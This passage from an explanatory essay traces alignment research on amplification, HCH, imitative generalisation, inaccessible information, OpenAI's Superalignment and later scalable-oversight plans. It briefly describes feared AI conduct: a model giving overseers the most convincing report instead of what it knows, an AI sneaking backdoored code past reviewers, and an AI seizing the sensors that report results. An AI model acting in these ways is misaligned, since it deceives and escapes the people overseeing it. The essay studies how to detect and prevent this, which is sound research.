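In her example, people have to sort photographs of dogs into breeds they don't know. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. In the new ones, some are on grass. A network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half mean "husky", which works until the snow is gone. So training searches instead for a set of notes, z, that maximises

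log(how plausible people find z) + log(how likely people using z find the known labels)

One possible note is that lots of white at the bottom of a photograph means a husky. Another is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well. If people find the note about wolves 1,000 times as plausible, the search ranks it higher. People then use the notes to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labelling. Other models learn to predict how plausible people would find a note and how they would label photographs using it, so people don't have to assess every note in the search.

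For translation, z might be a grammar and a dictionary. The search has to go through the sentences only during training, and afterwards people can look things up in z. Barnes thought debate could match this only if its tree included branches as large as the whole dataset, which would take an impractical amount of computation.

A weak HCH matters less here because people don't have to discover the pattern themselves. But they still have to judge and use z, and a useful z may be far too long for one person to read. Barnes suggested using amplification and debate to handle this, so the work would again have to be split into parts.

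Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from written notes alone, which would have to explain how to work through each image pixel by pixel. She suggests that z could include a neural network with labelled parts, such as one that responds to floppy ears. People would then have to check the labels. A part that detects snow would look like a husky detector on all the old photographs, and somebody would have to notice that ears and fur did not affect it. Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

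### Knowledge that people can't get out of a model

Christiano has also worried about what he calls inaccessible information. For example, people can check what Alice says next but not what she is thinking, and a bank statement may not show how much money someone really has. A model may need such information to make good predictions, yet never include it in its answers.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that invented machine learning before Newtonian mechanics. People train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts their positions many days ahead, but people might still learn nothing about gravity from it.

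Asking the model to explain itself may not work. If the developers reward explanations that are consistent and believable, a model that reports what it has worked out about Alice's thoughts would earn the same reward as one that gives whatever report the developers would find most convincing. Christiano fears that training would favour the second model because it may be simpler.

This becomes a competitive problem if other people's AI can act on information that overseers can't access. Christiano compares the overseers to a company that makes every decision by running experiments on things it can easily measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because the experiments would measure neither maintainability nor goodwill.

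He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution as AI kept improving. Eventually a model would need knowledge that amplification never produces, so distillation couldn't pass that knowledge on to the trained model. In effect, he had come to doubt that HCH would be universal enough. Adding more copies of H doesn't solve this if none of their questions leads to the missing information.

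By December 2022 his research focused on this gap. In a discussion that the AI safety company Conjecture published, he described one network with two parts, one that proposes plans and one that helps people evaluate them, both trained on the same data. He was working on cases in which the planning part has implicitly learned something about a plan's consequences, but the evaluating part doesn't use it in its answers.

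### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Leike had also led the work on recursive reward modelling. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

That year, a commenter asked online whether OpenAI's plan continued the earlier work on amplification and debate. Christiano replied that Leike's reasons for expecting recursive reward modelling to be safe were rather different from the case for amplification. He wrote that Leike's approach "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH" and relied instead on claims about attack and defence between teams of weak agents and strong agents. The hope is that a team of weaker systems can catch a stronger one doing something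 harmful, even if the team couldn't do the stronger system's work.

Leike wasn't entirely sure what Christiano meant and gave his own version. He asked whether a smart AI could sneak malicious code past a motivated human supervisor who has a similarly smart AI trained to help find problems. This version is easier for the defenders than Christiano's because they have an AI about as smart as the attacker.

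Either version requires less of people than HCH does, since the defenders need to find only one serious flaw. They may still have to split up the search. If a backdoor depends on ten harmless-looking changes in ten different files, reviewers who each read one file will miss it. But developers can measure how good the defenders are by planting flaws and counting how many they find, which nobody can do for HCH's answers about economic policy.

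Christiano thought he was warier than Leike of letting AI systems carry out actions so that others could evaluate the consequences. He preferred to evaluate proposed actions before they were carried out. This can make a system less competitive, because it learns things about the consequences that its overseers don't know. Judging results avoids that problem, but it may reward an AI for seizing control of the sensors that report them. In 2023, he didn't think either problem was serious yet.

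The commenter had also found few recent arguments that HCH was good, and asked for some. They wondered why HCH should be a good target when human reasoning is so unreliable.

### A lower standard for alignment research

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike aims to align a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, rather than one that matches every rival. In the 2023 exchange, he accepted that supervising a system closely at every step would make it somewhat less competitive, but he thought this would matter less for alignment research than for a product competing in a market.

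Suppose a closely supervised system does alignment research three times as fast as people can, while a rival's system could do it 30 times as fast. The supervised system isn't performance competitive, but it still triples the pace of the research. It also doesn't need to be able to do other work, such as designing drugs or trading shares.

It does have to finish in time. Irving suggests that a method two to ten times slower than the alternatives might be usable during a temporary pause in AI development, but he thinks switching to such methods is hard while laboratories are racing. Lowering the standard for ability therefore doesn't remove competitive pressure.

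It also doesn't make the work easy to divide. Alignment research resembles Zhu's example of a scientist whose discoveries each build on the last, and people disagree about whether a tree could do such work. Somebody also has to judge the results. Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, plans to rely heavily on mathematics, partly because proofs make it easier to filter out false progress. But its founders point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgment of the best human researchers. They also expect their proofs to concern simplified models of AI, so even a correct proof would need support from experiments.

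### Research plans in 2025 and 2026

HCH has dropped out of the main research plans as a stated target, although amplification and the practice of splitting up work have not. Asked in June 2026 how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind intended to align superintelligence, Irving guessed that all three were combining:

- character training, which tries to give a model good general dispositions
- scalable oversight, in which models help to supervise themselves as they get stronger
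- a lot of monitoring, to catch bad behaviour and stamp it out

This is an outsider's summary, though Irving has worked at two of the three organizations. None of these methods requires a model to answer as HCH would.

The alignment team at UK AISI, where Irving was chief scientist, concentrated on theory and debate. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes the team's plan to write out the argument that a system trained by debate is safe, then break it into separate assumptions that many researchers could study at once. This plan also uses decomposition, but here experts divide up the research itself.

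Several members of the team have since moved to Resolution. Its founding statement groups amplification, debate and "scientist AI" under scalable oversight, one of its five areas of interest, but doesn't list HCH. ARC's current work on using a network's weights and training to read what it has learned doesn't involve a tree of people either.

Leike and Christiano both disagreed with the commenter in the 2023 exchange, who suspected that obfuscated arguments explained the change. Leike had never believed that amplification, debate or reward modelling would work indefinitely, and he didn't expect obfuscation to be a big obstacle for alignment research for some time. Christiano thought obfuscation was a large part of why amplification and debate wouldn't work indefinitely without new ideas, but he saw little sign that it mattered yet for systems only modestly better than people. He said that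 splitting up tasks was a core part of the default approach at all the laboratories, and that his main regret was working on it too early, with GPT-3.

Irving is more worried about what happens once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise. He thinks any scalable oversight method, including amplification, then has a good chance of running into obfuscated arguments. Resolution's founders add that practical training may never reach a method's ideal end point, even if that end point is safe. HCH shares this difficulty.
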